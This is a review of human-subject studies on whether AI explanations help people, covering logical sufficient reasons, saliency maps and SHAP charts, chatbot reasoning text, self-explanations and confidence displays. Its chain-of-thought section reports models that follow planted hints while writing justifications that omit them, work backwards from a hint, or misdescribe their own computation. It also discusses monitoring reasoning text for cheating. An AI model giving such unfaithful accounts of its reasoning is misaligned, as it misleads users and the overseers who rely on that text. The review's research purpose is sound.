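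This task is harder than reading an explanation of a single output. A sufficient reason for a loan decision lists a few facts, does not involve time, and has already been checked. But its readers also have to consider every case it covers instead of just the first one that comes to mind, which is where the participants made mistakes.

Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024) tried to correct the habit in *STL: Still Tricky Logic*. Their 55 participants played a similar game with only two possible answers, valid or invalid. Some had to draw three winning routes before calling a constraint valid, or one losing route before calling it invalid. This group took about twice as long as the control group but was not significantly more accurate (66% and 67% in two versions, against 62%). These figures leave out eight people who gave up.

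The routes people drew show part of the problem. When a constraint was invalid, people who answered wrongly were more likely than those who answered correctly to have drawn routes that obeyed it. The people who answered wrongly seem to have understood what the constraint required but considered only winning routes.

### Errors among trained readers

Training doesn't remove such errors. In *Little Tricky Logic*, Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) tested students from a university logic course and 29 researchers on linear temporal logic, a simpler related logic without measured times. The students got about 23% wrong and the researchers 15% when translating formulas into English, and 47% and 28% when translating English into formulas.

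One typical error concerns the word "until". In this logic, "red until green" means that the red light stays on until the green one comes on, and that the green one does eventually come on. About half of the 57 students in one year's class, who were using a notation with English words for the operators, overlooked the second part. In everyday English, "the doors stay locked until the train stops" doesn't imply that the train will ever stop, but the corresponding formula does. Putting a formula into ordinary words can therefore lead readers to make an error they would have avoided with symbols.

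### Proofs, counterexamples and missing statements

The studies so far tested whether people understand a logical statement. *In the Heart of the Beholder* (Borgwardt, Hirsch and colleagues, 2026) tested whether explanations help people understand the conclusions of a system based on description logic, a family of formal languages for defining categories and the relations between them. Software can draw conclusions from such definitions, and users sometimes want to know why a conclusion they expected is missing. For instance, if a pizza Margherita is defined only by a list of vegetarian ingredients, the software can't conclude that the pizza is vegetarian, because the definition doesn't rule out other ingredients.

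A *counterexample* explains the gap with a case that fits the definitions, such as a Margherita with added ham. *Abduction* explains it with a statement that would fill the gap, such as "a Margherita has no other ingredients". (Despite the name, this is not the same as an abductive explanation, or sufficient reason, for a classifier's output.)

In one experiment, 63 students saw counterexamples, abduction or no explanation, then judged whether similar statements followed from a set of definitions. Their average scores out of 24 were 21.5 with counterexamples, 20.8 with abduction and 21.2 with no explanation, and the differences weren't significant. Students scored so high without an explanation that there was little room to improve, and the experiment had fewer than half of the 158 participants the researchers had planned for, so the result doesn't show that the explanations are useless.

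In interviews with 18 regular users of Protégé, a program for editing such definitions, 16 said they would rather have abduction than no explanation, and 15 said the same of counterexamples. These are opinions from people who already knew the tool.

Another experiment tested whether people need less of a proof when they know the subject. The 95 participants studied two proofs set in invented worlds, one of magic and one of science fiction, and clicked to open the steps. Before one of the proofs, they watched a video that explained the background to about half its steps. The video made no significant difference to how many steps they opened, how long they took or how hard they found the task.

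Interviews with seven people who knew some logic suggest why. They could pass the comprehension questions from the wording, without reading the proof, and some opened every step because they doubted the video. Everyone in the experiment saw proofs, so it also can't show whether a proof is better than no explanation.

### Making logical explanations shorter

Saribatur, Langer and Schmid (2026) got clearer results in *The Dual Role of Abstracting over the Irrelevant in Symbolic Explanations* by changing what the explanations contained. They wrote small sets of logical rules for classifying flowers, mushrooms and cacti. Under one rule, a flower has a scent if it has spiky leaves, needs water and has a head larger than its leaves. A flower that grows in water or mud counts as needing water. The 99 participants did forward simulation with these rules in place of a trained model. For each type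 of plant or fungus, they read explanations of two examples and then classified six new ones without help.

The explanations came in a full version and three simplified ones. *Grouping* replaced "water" with "water or mud", since both lead to the same conclusion. *Removal* left out the spiky leaves, because every flower in the task had them. The third simplified version did both.

People who saw grouped details classified the new cases more accurately than people who saw the full explanation (p = 0.009). Removal alone did not significantly change accuracy. The paper credits removal with reducing effort, but people were significantly faster than with the full explanation only when removal was combined with grouping. They were also faster with this combination than with grouping alone, which supports the paper's interpretation. Some participant groups had fewer than 20 people, and the overall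 test for accuracy was barely significant (p = 0.049). None of the versions significantly changed people's confidence.

Across all the groups, people were right about 82% of the cases that met the rules but, again, did worse on those that didn't, at 70%. Lay people can evidently apply a short logical explanation in plain words to new cases.

Each simplification changes what a reader learns. Grouping adds information, since someone who reads only that a flower grows in water may not realise that mud would count too. Removal narrows the guarantee, because the shortened rule is correct for the flowers in the task but would wrongly predict a scent for a flower with smooth leaves.

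### Rules compared with charts and heat maps

Most experiments that compare rules with other explanations of classifiers use rules that have not been proven. The *Dataset resulting from the user study on comprehensibility of explainable AI algorithms* (2024) includes a typical example from the sampling tool Anchors. Participants read that a mushroom model would answer "edible" with 97.2% certainty whenever the listed conditions held. Anyone who took this for a strict rule would be wrong about the model's answer for roughly three in every 100 mushrooms that met the conditions.

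Comparisons of logical explanations with other kinds give conflicting results. *Explainable and Human-Grounded AI for Decision Support Systems* (2024), an overview, argues that if-then rules suit human reasoning because people only have to check the conditions and draw the conclusion. But it cites Hase and Bansal's experiment, in which LIME helped people predict a model's output on tabular data more than Anchors, which produces if-then rules, did.

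Kaufman, Endres and colleagues (2025), in *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?*, included Anchors, LIME and SHAP in studies with 818 non-experts. The better people understood a biased model, the less they trusted it, largely because they noticed the bias. The test of understanding probably favoured LIME and SHAP charts over Anchors' if-then rules, because it covered the size and direction of each feature's influence, which the rules don't contain.

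Cau, Hauptmann and colleagues (2023), in *Effects of AI and Logic-Style Explanations on Users' Decisions*, compared inductive, deductive and abductive explanations in tasks using handwritten digits and written reviews. Inductive explanations, which are based on examples, were the most persuasive and led people to accept wrong answers. The effects of deductive and abductive explanations varied with the task and the AI's uncertainty. In Cau and Spano's loan experiment, people gave more weight to the explanations, some of which were rules, than to the AI's prediction, confidence and accuracy.

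*One Explanation is Not Enough* (Shitole, Li and colleagues, 2020) provides the closest comparison with saliency maps. They divided each photograph into 49 squares and searched for minimal sets of squares that kept the classifier's confidence at 90% or more of its original level. Photographs often had more than one such set. A graph displayed up to three of these sets and how far the confidence fell as squares were removed.

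Sixty engineering students saw either this graph, a Grad-CAM map, or a map from I-GOS, another saliency method. They then chose which of two partly covered versions of the photograph would get the higher confidence score. On average, they got 8.6 out of 10 right with the graph, 5.3 with Grad-CAM and 5.4 with I-GOS, compared with 5 expected from guessing.

That is a large advantage, but the graph nearly contained the answers. It listed the classifier's confidence for various partly covered versions of the image, and clicking on an option highlighted the relevant parts. Another group, who saw the sufficient regions without the graph, scored significantly lower than people with the full display. The regions also came from a search that blacked out the other squares, so they were not proven sufficient for everything those squares could contain.

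*Bridging the Gap* (2020) compared saliency maps with statements of the conditions required for a move in a computer game. However, it tested whether people understood the game, not whether they could predict a classifier's output.

### The missing trial

No published experiment appears to have given lay people proved sufficient reasons and compared them with a saliency map, a SHAP chart or a confidence score. This gap is less surprising because the field rarely tests anything on people. *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (2025) found some form of human evaluation in only 128 of 18,254 papers. In recent formal work, *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* (Amgoud and Cooper, 2026) distinguishes five types of counterfactual, but none of its six listed contributions tests whether users can tell the types apart.

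A trial could use a loan model small enough for a solver to prove that each reason guarantees the decision. Some participants would see only the decision, and others would also see a confidence score, a SHAP chart or a sufficient reason. The trial should present both the SHAP explanation and the sufficient reason as a picture and as text, to separate the effect of the method from that of its presentation. A placebo group would see randomly chosen facts in place of the sufficient reason.

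Participants would first study some decisions, then predict the model's decisions on new applicants without seeing explanations. The earlier model, for example, approves applicants who have a high income and either a clean record or a guarantor. A participant might have learned that a high income and a guarantor are enough for approval, and could then predict the decision for a new applicant who has both and a past default. That rule doesn't cover an applicant with a high income, a clean record and no guarantor, but a participant who mistakes "enough" for "necessary" will wrongly predict a refusal. The trial should include both kinds of applicant, because testing only the first kind would favour sufficient reasons.

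Participants would then judge whether applicants will repay while viewing the display from a model that is sometimes wrong. A proof might increase over-reliance if people mistake a guarantee about the model's decision for a guarantee about the applicant. Another group should see a sufficient reason and a confidence score together. *Beyond Explaining Predictions* (2026) points out that standard sufficient reasons guarantee the predicted class but not the confidence. Another applicant with the same facts listed in the reason would get the same decision, but perhaps with 55% confidence instead of 95%.

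The trial would have to be large. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference of $\Delta$ between two groups whose scores have a standard deviation of $\sigma$, each group needs about

$$n \approx \frac{16\,\sigma^2}{\Delta^2}$$

people. If scores vary by 15 percentage points, as they did in the experiment by Hurley and colleagues, detecting a difference of 5 points takes 144 people per group. With eight groups, that is about 1,150 people, fewer than took part in the wildfire experiment on narrowed choices. Borgwardt and colleagues also recommend a pilot study to check that the questions are neither too easy nor too hard, and supervised sessions in place of unsupervised questionnaires.

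### Guarantees for auditors

Advocates of formal methods can argue that a guarantee protects people even if they can't read it. A regulator could use a solver to check whether changing only an applicant's sex would ever change the decision. If the solver proves that it never would, every applicant benefits, much as passengers benefit from an aircraft's safety certificate without reading it. A SHAP chart can't provide this guarantee, because its averages can hide a decisive feature. *Interpretable and Explainable Surrogate Modeling for Simulations* (2026) recommends sufficient reasons for aerospace and structural engineering where the rules require formal certification, and Marques-Silva makes a similar case for high-risk uses in general. One legal expert interviewed by State and colleagues also thought that customers could contest a decision without understanding the explanation, but was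 talking about SHAP.

This is a good reason to develop proofs, but not to show them to users. Their value also depends on auditors asking the right questions. A solver can check a property without error, but a person has to choose it, and the formal-methods specialists in the capture-the-flag experiment were confident even when they misjudged what a constraint allowed. Hurley and colleagues quote the safety engineer Nancy Leveson, who attributes virtually all accidents involving software to unsafe requirements, not to mistakes in implementing them. An auditor who asks only about sex would pass a model that penalises part-time work, even if most part-time workers are women. Hurley and colleagues suggest testing lawyers, compliance officers and forensic accountants, whose training in finding exceptions may be more useful for this work than knowledge of logic.

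## Do displays convey how chat assistants reach their answers?

Automated proofs are practical for a small loan model but not for the huge neural networks behind chat assistants. Assistants display mostly text. Given the photograph of the coastline, an assistant can answer "lighthouse" and add that the tower is white, narrows towards the top and stands on a headland. A saliency map can only mark the tower, so text might succeed where maps failed, as they did with the two fox species. But an assistant that had relied on the rocks and ignored the tower could write the same sentence, so readers still need to know whether the explanation matches how the model reached its answer.

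Users may see reasoning text, which the model writes before its answer, or a summary of that text. They may also see a *post-hoc explanation*, a justification the model writes after answering. Researchers have tested all of these on people, mostly with models older than today's assistants.

### Which sentence led to which

A reader who wants to learn from reasoning text how a model reached its answer has to know, at a minimum, which steps influenced later ones. Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, tested this with 30 texts that two open models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen-3, had written for 15 school maths problems. They deleted one earlier sentence at a time, kept the others, and had the model write the next sentence again. If $q$ is the problem, $s_1, \dots, s_{t-1}$ the text so far and $M$ the sentence the model writes next, an earlier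 sentence $s_c$ influences sentence $s_t$ when

$$M(q, s_1, \dots, s_{t-1}) \not\approx M(q, s_1, \dots, s_{c-1}, s_{c+1}, \dots, s_{t-1})$$

where $\not\approx$ means "differs in meaning from". The models ran without randomness, so only the deletion could cause a change. Another language model rated the similarity of the old and new sentences from 0 to 10, and Levy and colleagues used only the clear cases, with ratings of at most 2 or at least 8.

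Eighty people with university degrees then answered the same 50 questions. Each question showed a text up to a target sentence and marked four earlier sentences, exactly one of which influenced the target. As a hint, participants saw how the target would begin if that sentence were missing.

In one of the problems, James runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week, and the model has to find the weekly total. The target sentence is "Each sprint is 60 meters", and these are the options:

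| Option | Sentence in the model's text | Does deleting it change the target? |
|---|---|---|
| A | "Okay, let's see. James is doing sprints, right?" | No |
| B | A restatement of the problem, including the 60 metres | No |
| C | "Hmm, let me break this down step by step." | Yes |
| D | "First, let's understand the components here." | No |

Removing B does not change the sentence the model writes, because the model can still get the number from the problem. When C is removed, the model starts to work out what to find first. B is the tempting choice because it is the only option that contains the number in the target.

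On average, participants answered 29% of questions correctly, compared with 25% expected from guessing, and the best participant got 48%. Neither a technical background nor experience with AI made a significant difference, and people who spent longer on a question did no better on it. On 25 of the questions, at least half the participants chose the same answer, but that answer was right only 40% of the time. People scored 37.8% on DeepSeek-R1's texts but 20.9% on Qwen-3's, which is worse than guessing, so their intuitions about Qwen-3 seem to have misled them.

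The experiment defines influence narrowly. A sentence doesn't count as influential if its content also appears elsewhere, just as deleting the clean record in the earlier loan example would have changed nothing because the applicant had a guarantor. And a target counts as changed even if the model reaches the same total of 540 metres by another route. The experiment therefore shows that people can't tell what influences the text from one sentence to the next, but it is weaker evidence that they misunderstand why the model answered 540. The problems were also so easy for both models that the models may hardly have needed the text to solve them.

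### Is reasoning text an explanation?

In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue that reasoning text, or chain-of-thought, isn't enough to explain a model unless someone verifies it. They set four conditions for a faithful explanation: each step must matter to the answer, the answer must depend on the steps, no critical cause may be missing, and the steps should meet the field's standards of good reasoning.

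The clearest failures to convey how a model reached its answer come from experiments that plant a hint in the prompt, such as "the answer is C". Models often adopt the hinted answer and then write a justification that doesn't mention the hint. In one experiment, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. Another experiment found 59% for DeepSeek-R1, so the rate depends on the test, and some researchers think such tests exaggerate the problem. In another case, a model received a trigonometry problem with a hint that the answer was 4. It wrote a derivation that arrived at 4, but analysis of its internal activity showed that it had worked backwards from the hint.

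Barez and colleagues suspect this happens because these networks perform many computations in parallel, while a text presents one step after another and so can give at best a partial account. When Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59, it combined a stored pattern for sums of about that size with features that perform addition. But when asked how it had found the answer, it described the schoolbook method of adding digits and carrying the one.

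Researchers themselves often assume that the text reflects the model's computation. Barez and colleagues had a language model classify 1,000 recent papers on the technique, and about 22% built a method or a safety argument on that assumption. Among 35 papers on medical AI, 14 did.

One reply is that on hard problems the text is part of the computation. If a model can't solve a problem without writing down intermediate results and using them, someone who reads them sees some of the real work. Developers monitor reasoning text for signs of cheating for the same reason, and this doesn't require the text to be complete. Barez and colleagues largely accept the point and want researchers to measure faithfulness task by task. They add that models sometimes improve when they can write meaningless filler, such as rows of dots, before answering. Better answers therefore don't prove that the model used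 the words as a reader would.

Another reply is that a sound argument is useful even if the model reached its answer in some other way. For example, a doctor can check a diagnosis against the textbook reasons a model gives, even if the model copied the diagnosis from a similar case. Barez and colleagues worry that such reasons invite too much trust and hide systematic errors. Both points seem right, because the reasons can help the doctor judge whether this diagnosis is plausible but not predict when the model will fail.

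Defenders also point out that people give unfaithful accounts of their own decisions. Barez and colleagues answer that in critical fields others can check people's accounts against documents and other evidence, and that engineers can inspect a model's internal activity in a way nobody can inspect a colleague's brain. This justifies a stricter standard for models, though current inspection tools need a lot of resources and are hard to use on large models.

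A better layout might help if readers struggle mainly because reasoning text is long and unstructured. *Improving LLM Interpretability with User-Centric Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Schröppel, 2026) tested an interface in which a model divided its solutions into self-contained steps, each with a goal, premises and a partial result. Users could click on a step to see which earlier steps it relied on, or correct a step and have the model redo the rest. Eighty people used either this interface or ordinary step-by-step text to check four solutions to school maths problems, including two wrong solutions.

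People found the new interface significantly easier to use and more useful. But they judged 62% of the solutions correctly, compared with 68% for those who read ordinary text, a difference that was not significant. Of the 37 people with the new interface, 13 caught at least one of the two errors, compared with 24 of the 43 who read ordinary text. That gap could also be due to chance, but it gives no sign that the interface helped. Schröppel suggests that length may have cancelled out the advantages of structure, since the structured solutions were about three times as long. The model also supplied the links between steps, so the links showed users which steps the model listed as connected. Levy and colleagues' deletions show that the real influences can be quite different.

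### Predicting a model from its own explanation

*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026) tested explanations more directly. Its 28 participants saw GPT-4's answer to a yes-or-no question and predicted its answer to an altered version of the question. For example, if the first question was whether all birds fly, the second might be whether some birds do. Participants predicted first without GPT-4's explanation of its original answer and then with it.

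With explanations, people's accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, a gain of 14 correct predictions in 700 that could easily be chance. Their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. Explanations therefore had a much clearer effect on confidence than on accuracy, although Hong and Roth conclude that they help people anticipate the model. Results also varied with how the second question differed from the first. When it reversed an assumption in the first, people did worse than a coin toss, predicting correctly 36% of the time without explanations and 40% with them.

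Participants' written comments suggest that an explanation helped when it stated a criterion that also settled the new question. One explanation mentioned a programme that gives free or cheaper school lunches to eligible pupils, and a participant used this to predict the answer to a question about who is guaranteed lunch. An explanation didn't help when the new question changed a condition it hadn't covered, and it did harm when a persuasive detail distracted people from a simple guess that would have been right. An explanation that compared postal workers with people in more dangerous jobs led one participant to expect that the model would call police work dangerous.

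Language models that stood in for the participants gained much more from such explanations, about 30 percentage points for a weaker model and 15 for a stronger one. The models could decline to guess, so part of the gain may come from answering more often. On questions with two possible answers, their predictions matched the human participants' only about 60% of the time, which is another reason not to treat simulated users as a substitute for people.

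It also limits what one can conclude from *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, which compares a model's own explanations with feature attributions put into words. The predictor was again a language model. It saw a smaller model's answer to a question about a passage, then predicted that model's answer to another question about the same passage. An attribution method had ranked the passage's sentences or words by their influence on the first answer, and a template turned the ranking into a statement such as "the model mainly relies on the following sentences". The table shows how much each kind of explanation raised the share of exactly correct predictions across three models.

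| Explanation | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Step-by-step reasoning | 18 to 24 |
| Most influential sentence | 10 to 17 |
| Post-hoc explanation | 3 to 4 |
| Top-ranked evidence, rewritten in fluent prose | about 2 |
| Most influential word | −1 to 1 |

Attributions that plainly stated the most influential sentence did surprisingly well, and better than the model's own post-hoc explanation. Rewriting them in fluent prose removed most of their benefit. Attributions that gave only single words barely helped, probably because the words lacked context.

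Step-by-step reasoning performed best, but much of its advantage had little to do with the particular model. One model's reasoning raised prediction accuracy by 24 points for that model and by 18 points on average for the others, so most of the benefit probably came from information about the passage. In the paper's example of a successful prediction, the passage didn't mention a certain office, according to the reasoning, and the new question was when that office was founded. The predictor could get the answer from the reasoning without learning how the model works.

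### Accepting right and wrong answers

Most users have to decide whether to believe an assistant's answer, but will never try to predict its next one. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) studied this decision in high-school graduates who couldn't easily check the answers themselves. Participants saw eight mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from a very hard Indian engineering entrance exam. DeepSeek-R1 answered four of them correctly. Participants earned a bonus for each answer they correctly judged to be right or wrong.

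Each of the five conditions had 25 people. One group saw only the answer. Each of the others also saw either R1's full reasoning text, a summary of it, an argument for the answer, or arguments for and against it. A different model, DeepSeek V3, wrote the arguments. The last column of the table gives the share of cases in which people said the text helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer.

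| Display | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Found the text helpful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | – |
| Reasoning text | 75.0% | 54.0% | 56.5% |
| Summary of reasoning text | 66.0% | 51.0% | 64.0% |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 83.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 72.4% |

In Palod and colleagues' study, people who saw the reasoning text accepted about 15 points more of the right answers and no more of the wrong ones. This doesn't support the paper's conclusion that reasoning text makes people accept answers whether or not they are correct. That conclusion better fits the one-sided argument, which raised acceptance of both right and wrong answers, much as language-model text did in the dermatology trial. "False trust", the share of accepted answers that were wrong, was 47.3% for people who saw only the answer and lower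 with every kind of text, including reasoning text (41.9%).

People accepted the fewest wrong answers when shown the two-sided display, which supports Miller's case for showing evidence against an answer as well as for it. But each percentage is based on only about 100 judgements, so the fall from 54.2% to 46.9% could easily be due to chance. Overall accuracy was 60.4% with either the two-sided display or the reasoning text, compared with 53.8% with the answer alone and 50% for guessing.

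Reasoning text may have helped people partly because a muddled text was a crude warning that the model was struggling. When people found the text unhelpful, they accepted only 36% of the answers and were right in 67% of their judgements, compared with 87% and 56% when they found it helpful. If muddled text does act as a warning, tidying it up could remove that warning, and Palod and colleagues note that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic show their users something like a summary instead of the original. The difference between the full text and the summary in this experiment is too small to show whether it does.

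The helpfulness ratings are further evidence that people can't recognise a faithful account. They rated text from a model that hadn't produced the answer as most helpful for understanding how the AI had reached its answer, and the text R1 wrote while reaching that answer as least helpful.

People may also mistake length for quality. Steyvers and colleagues (2025), cited by Palod and colleagues, found in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* that people overestimate a model's accuracy when they read its default explanations. Longer explanations made people more confident, even when the answers were no more accurate.

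For experts, however, length can't be the only thing that matters. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues found in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* that the longest explanations helped least. They gave 101 American radiologists 20 real cases, each with a short description and at least one scan, and asked them to type a diagnosis. One group worked alone. The others saw advice from GPT-4 as a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with reasons, or a step-by-step explanation.

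| GPT-4's advice | Average length | GPT-4's own accuracy | Radiologists' gain over working alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis with little or no explanation | 63 words | 75% | 5.0 points (not significant) |
| Five possible diagnoses | 209 words | 65% (first on the list) | 2.5 points (not significant) |
| Step-by-step explanation | 189 words | 80% | 12.2 points |

Radiologists who saw the step-by-step explanation were 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw the brief diagnosis, and Spitzer and colleagues credit the explanation with helping them spot and correct the model's errors. That is plausible for specialists, who can compare each reason with the scan. But the three prompts also produced different diagnoses. The step-by-step version was right on 16 of the 20 cases, the brief version on 15, and the first item on the list on 13, so the displays rank in the same order by radiologists'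 accuracy as by the accuracy of the model's diagnoses. The one extra correct diagnosis could account for up to 5 of the 7.2 points if every radiologist followed it, though it probably accounts for less. The 7.2-point estimate is also uncertain. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.3 to 14.2 points, and after adjustment for the radiologists' experience and other characteristics, the advantage was significant only at the 10% level. Separating the effect of the explanation from that of the diagnosis would require an experiment that attaches different explanations to the same diagnosis.

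The step-by-step explanations also may not show how GPT-4 reached its diagnosis. In the paper's example, the explanation opens with "metastatic ocular melanoma" and then lists findings that support it. A radiologist can use such a list to check the diagnosis without learning anything about the model.

### Confidence in a written answer

A classifier's confidence score applies to a single label, whereas an assistant's answer may contain a dozen claims, some much less reliable than others. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) compared three ways of marking these differences. The 192 participants answered eight hard medical questions with the help of a language model that was right on four of them. They could also follow the links in its answer or search the web.

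One group saw a single uncertainty score for the whole answer, which the model had stated itself. Another saw a diagram that split the answer into a central claim and the arguments for and against it, each with its own score. Villavicencio and colleagues call this the relation level. A third group saw the answer with uncertain words shaded red. These scores came from the probabilities that the model assigns to each *token*, a word or piece of a word, as it writes. For a word made of $k$ tokens with probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_k$, the uncertainty was

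$$1 - \exp\Bigl(\tfrac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\log p_i\Bigr)$$

A word made of two tokens with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.4 therefore gets an uncertainty of 40%. This figure reflects the probability the model assigned to its wording. A word can score badly simply because a synonym would have worked as well, and false statements the model has learned thoroughly can get good scores.

| Uncertainty shown | Agreed with the AI | Answered correctly | Confidence in own answer (1–5) |
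|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.4% | 65.7% | 4.25 |
| For the whole answer | 65.7% | 61.7% | 4.09 |
| For each argument | 66.9% | 64.6% | 3.96 |
| For each word | 73.0% | 64.8% | 4.16 |

None of the displays significantly changed accuracy. Shading uncertain words made people agree with the AI more, by about 6 points whether it was right or wrong, so a display meant to encourage caution had the same effect as a persuasive explanation. The other two displays lowered people's confidence in their own answers without making them agree more. People who saw the argument diagram also checked less, clicking on links in about 32% of cases, compared with 56% for people who were shown no uncertainty information. Villavicencio and colleagues think the diagram may have seemed informative enough to make outside sources unnecessary. Checking less for that reason would be justified only if the scores were reliable,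 and the researchers note that models are often overconfident when they are wrong.

The three displays differed in their level of detail and in how the scores were computed and drawn. Villavicencio and colleagues defend this as realistic, since each level needs its own method, but the effects may come from the red shading or the diagram itself rather than the level of detail.

*When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) tested simpler signals on far more people. Each of 5,151 American users of AI saw one exchange with a chatbot, about a house plant, a physics calculation or the dose of a blood-pressure drug. The answer was right or wrong, and came with a confidence label, a percentage, sources, sources with cautious or confident wording, or nothing. Warren and colleagues set confidence high or low independently of whether the answer was right, so the signal gave no information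 about correctness.

People rated answers marked with high confidence as slightly more accurate than those marked with low confidence (3.77 against 3.62 on a five-point scale), and rated correct answers above incorrect ones by the same margin (3.77 against 3.62). The arbitrary labels therefore affected ratings as much as actual correctness did, but both effects were small. Differences in trust between the types of signal disappeared once participants learned whether the answer was right and so no longer needed a signal. Trust fell further after answers marked with high confidence than after those marked with low confidence. Participants didn't have to act on the answers, so the experiment doesn't show whether the signals would change decisions.

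Eight users who were interviewed disagreed about what an assistant's confidence means. Some took a percentage as the chance that the answer was right, and others as the share of the answer that was accurate or matched its source. One thought high confidence meant the system had already checked the answer, so there was no need to check it again. Several switched between meanings during their interview. In a separate survey of 1,000 users, asking the assistant for its confidence was among the least common ways to verify an answer, well behind looking things up online.

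Even a user who reads the number as intended may be misled about what it tracks. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, had language models answer questions and state their confidence. In a later step, each model saw its answer again and chose either to give it to an imaginary user or to say "I don't know". Kumaran then measured how well the stated confidence predicted that choice and how well it predicted whether the answer was right. The measure, called AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, or that an answer the model stands by has a higher score than one it withdraws. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance. The quantity of interest is the difference

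$$\Delta = \text{AUROC}_{\text{choice}} - \text{AUROC}_{\text{correctness}}$$

For four models that answer without reasoning text, the median difference was 0.13 when they picked a confidence label and 0.20 when they gave a number from 0 to 100. It was about 0.02 for confidence computed from the probabilities the models assigned to the answer options. Those probabilities were also better at separating right answers from wrong ones, with values of 0.62 to 0.80, compared with 0.51 to 0.68 for stated confidence. Kumaran found the same pattern for stated confidence in four models that write reasoning text.

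Such a difference could arise even if stated confidence were just a noisy estimate of correctness and the model withdrew every answer below some confidence level. To rule this out, Kumaran removed the part of stated confidence that the internal probabilities could account for. The remainder still predicted whether the model would stand by its answer, but barely predicted whether the answer was right. The study tested models, not users, and stated confidence does contain some information about correctness. But when an assistant writes "90% confident", the number may be a better indication of how likely the assistant is to stand by its answer than of how likely the answer is to be right.
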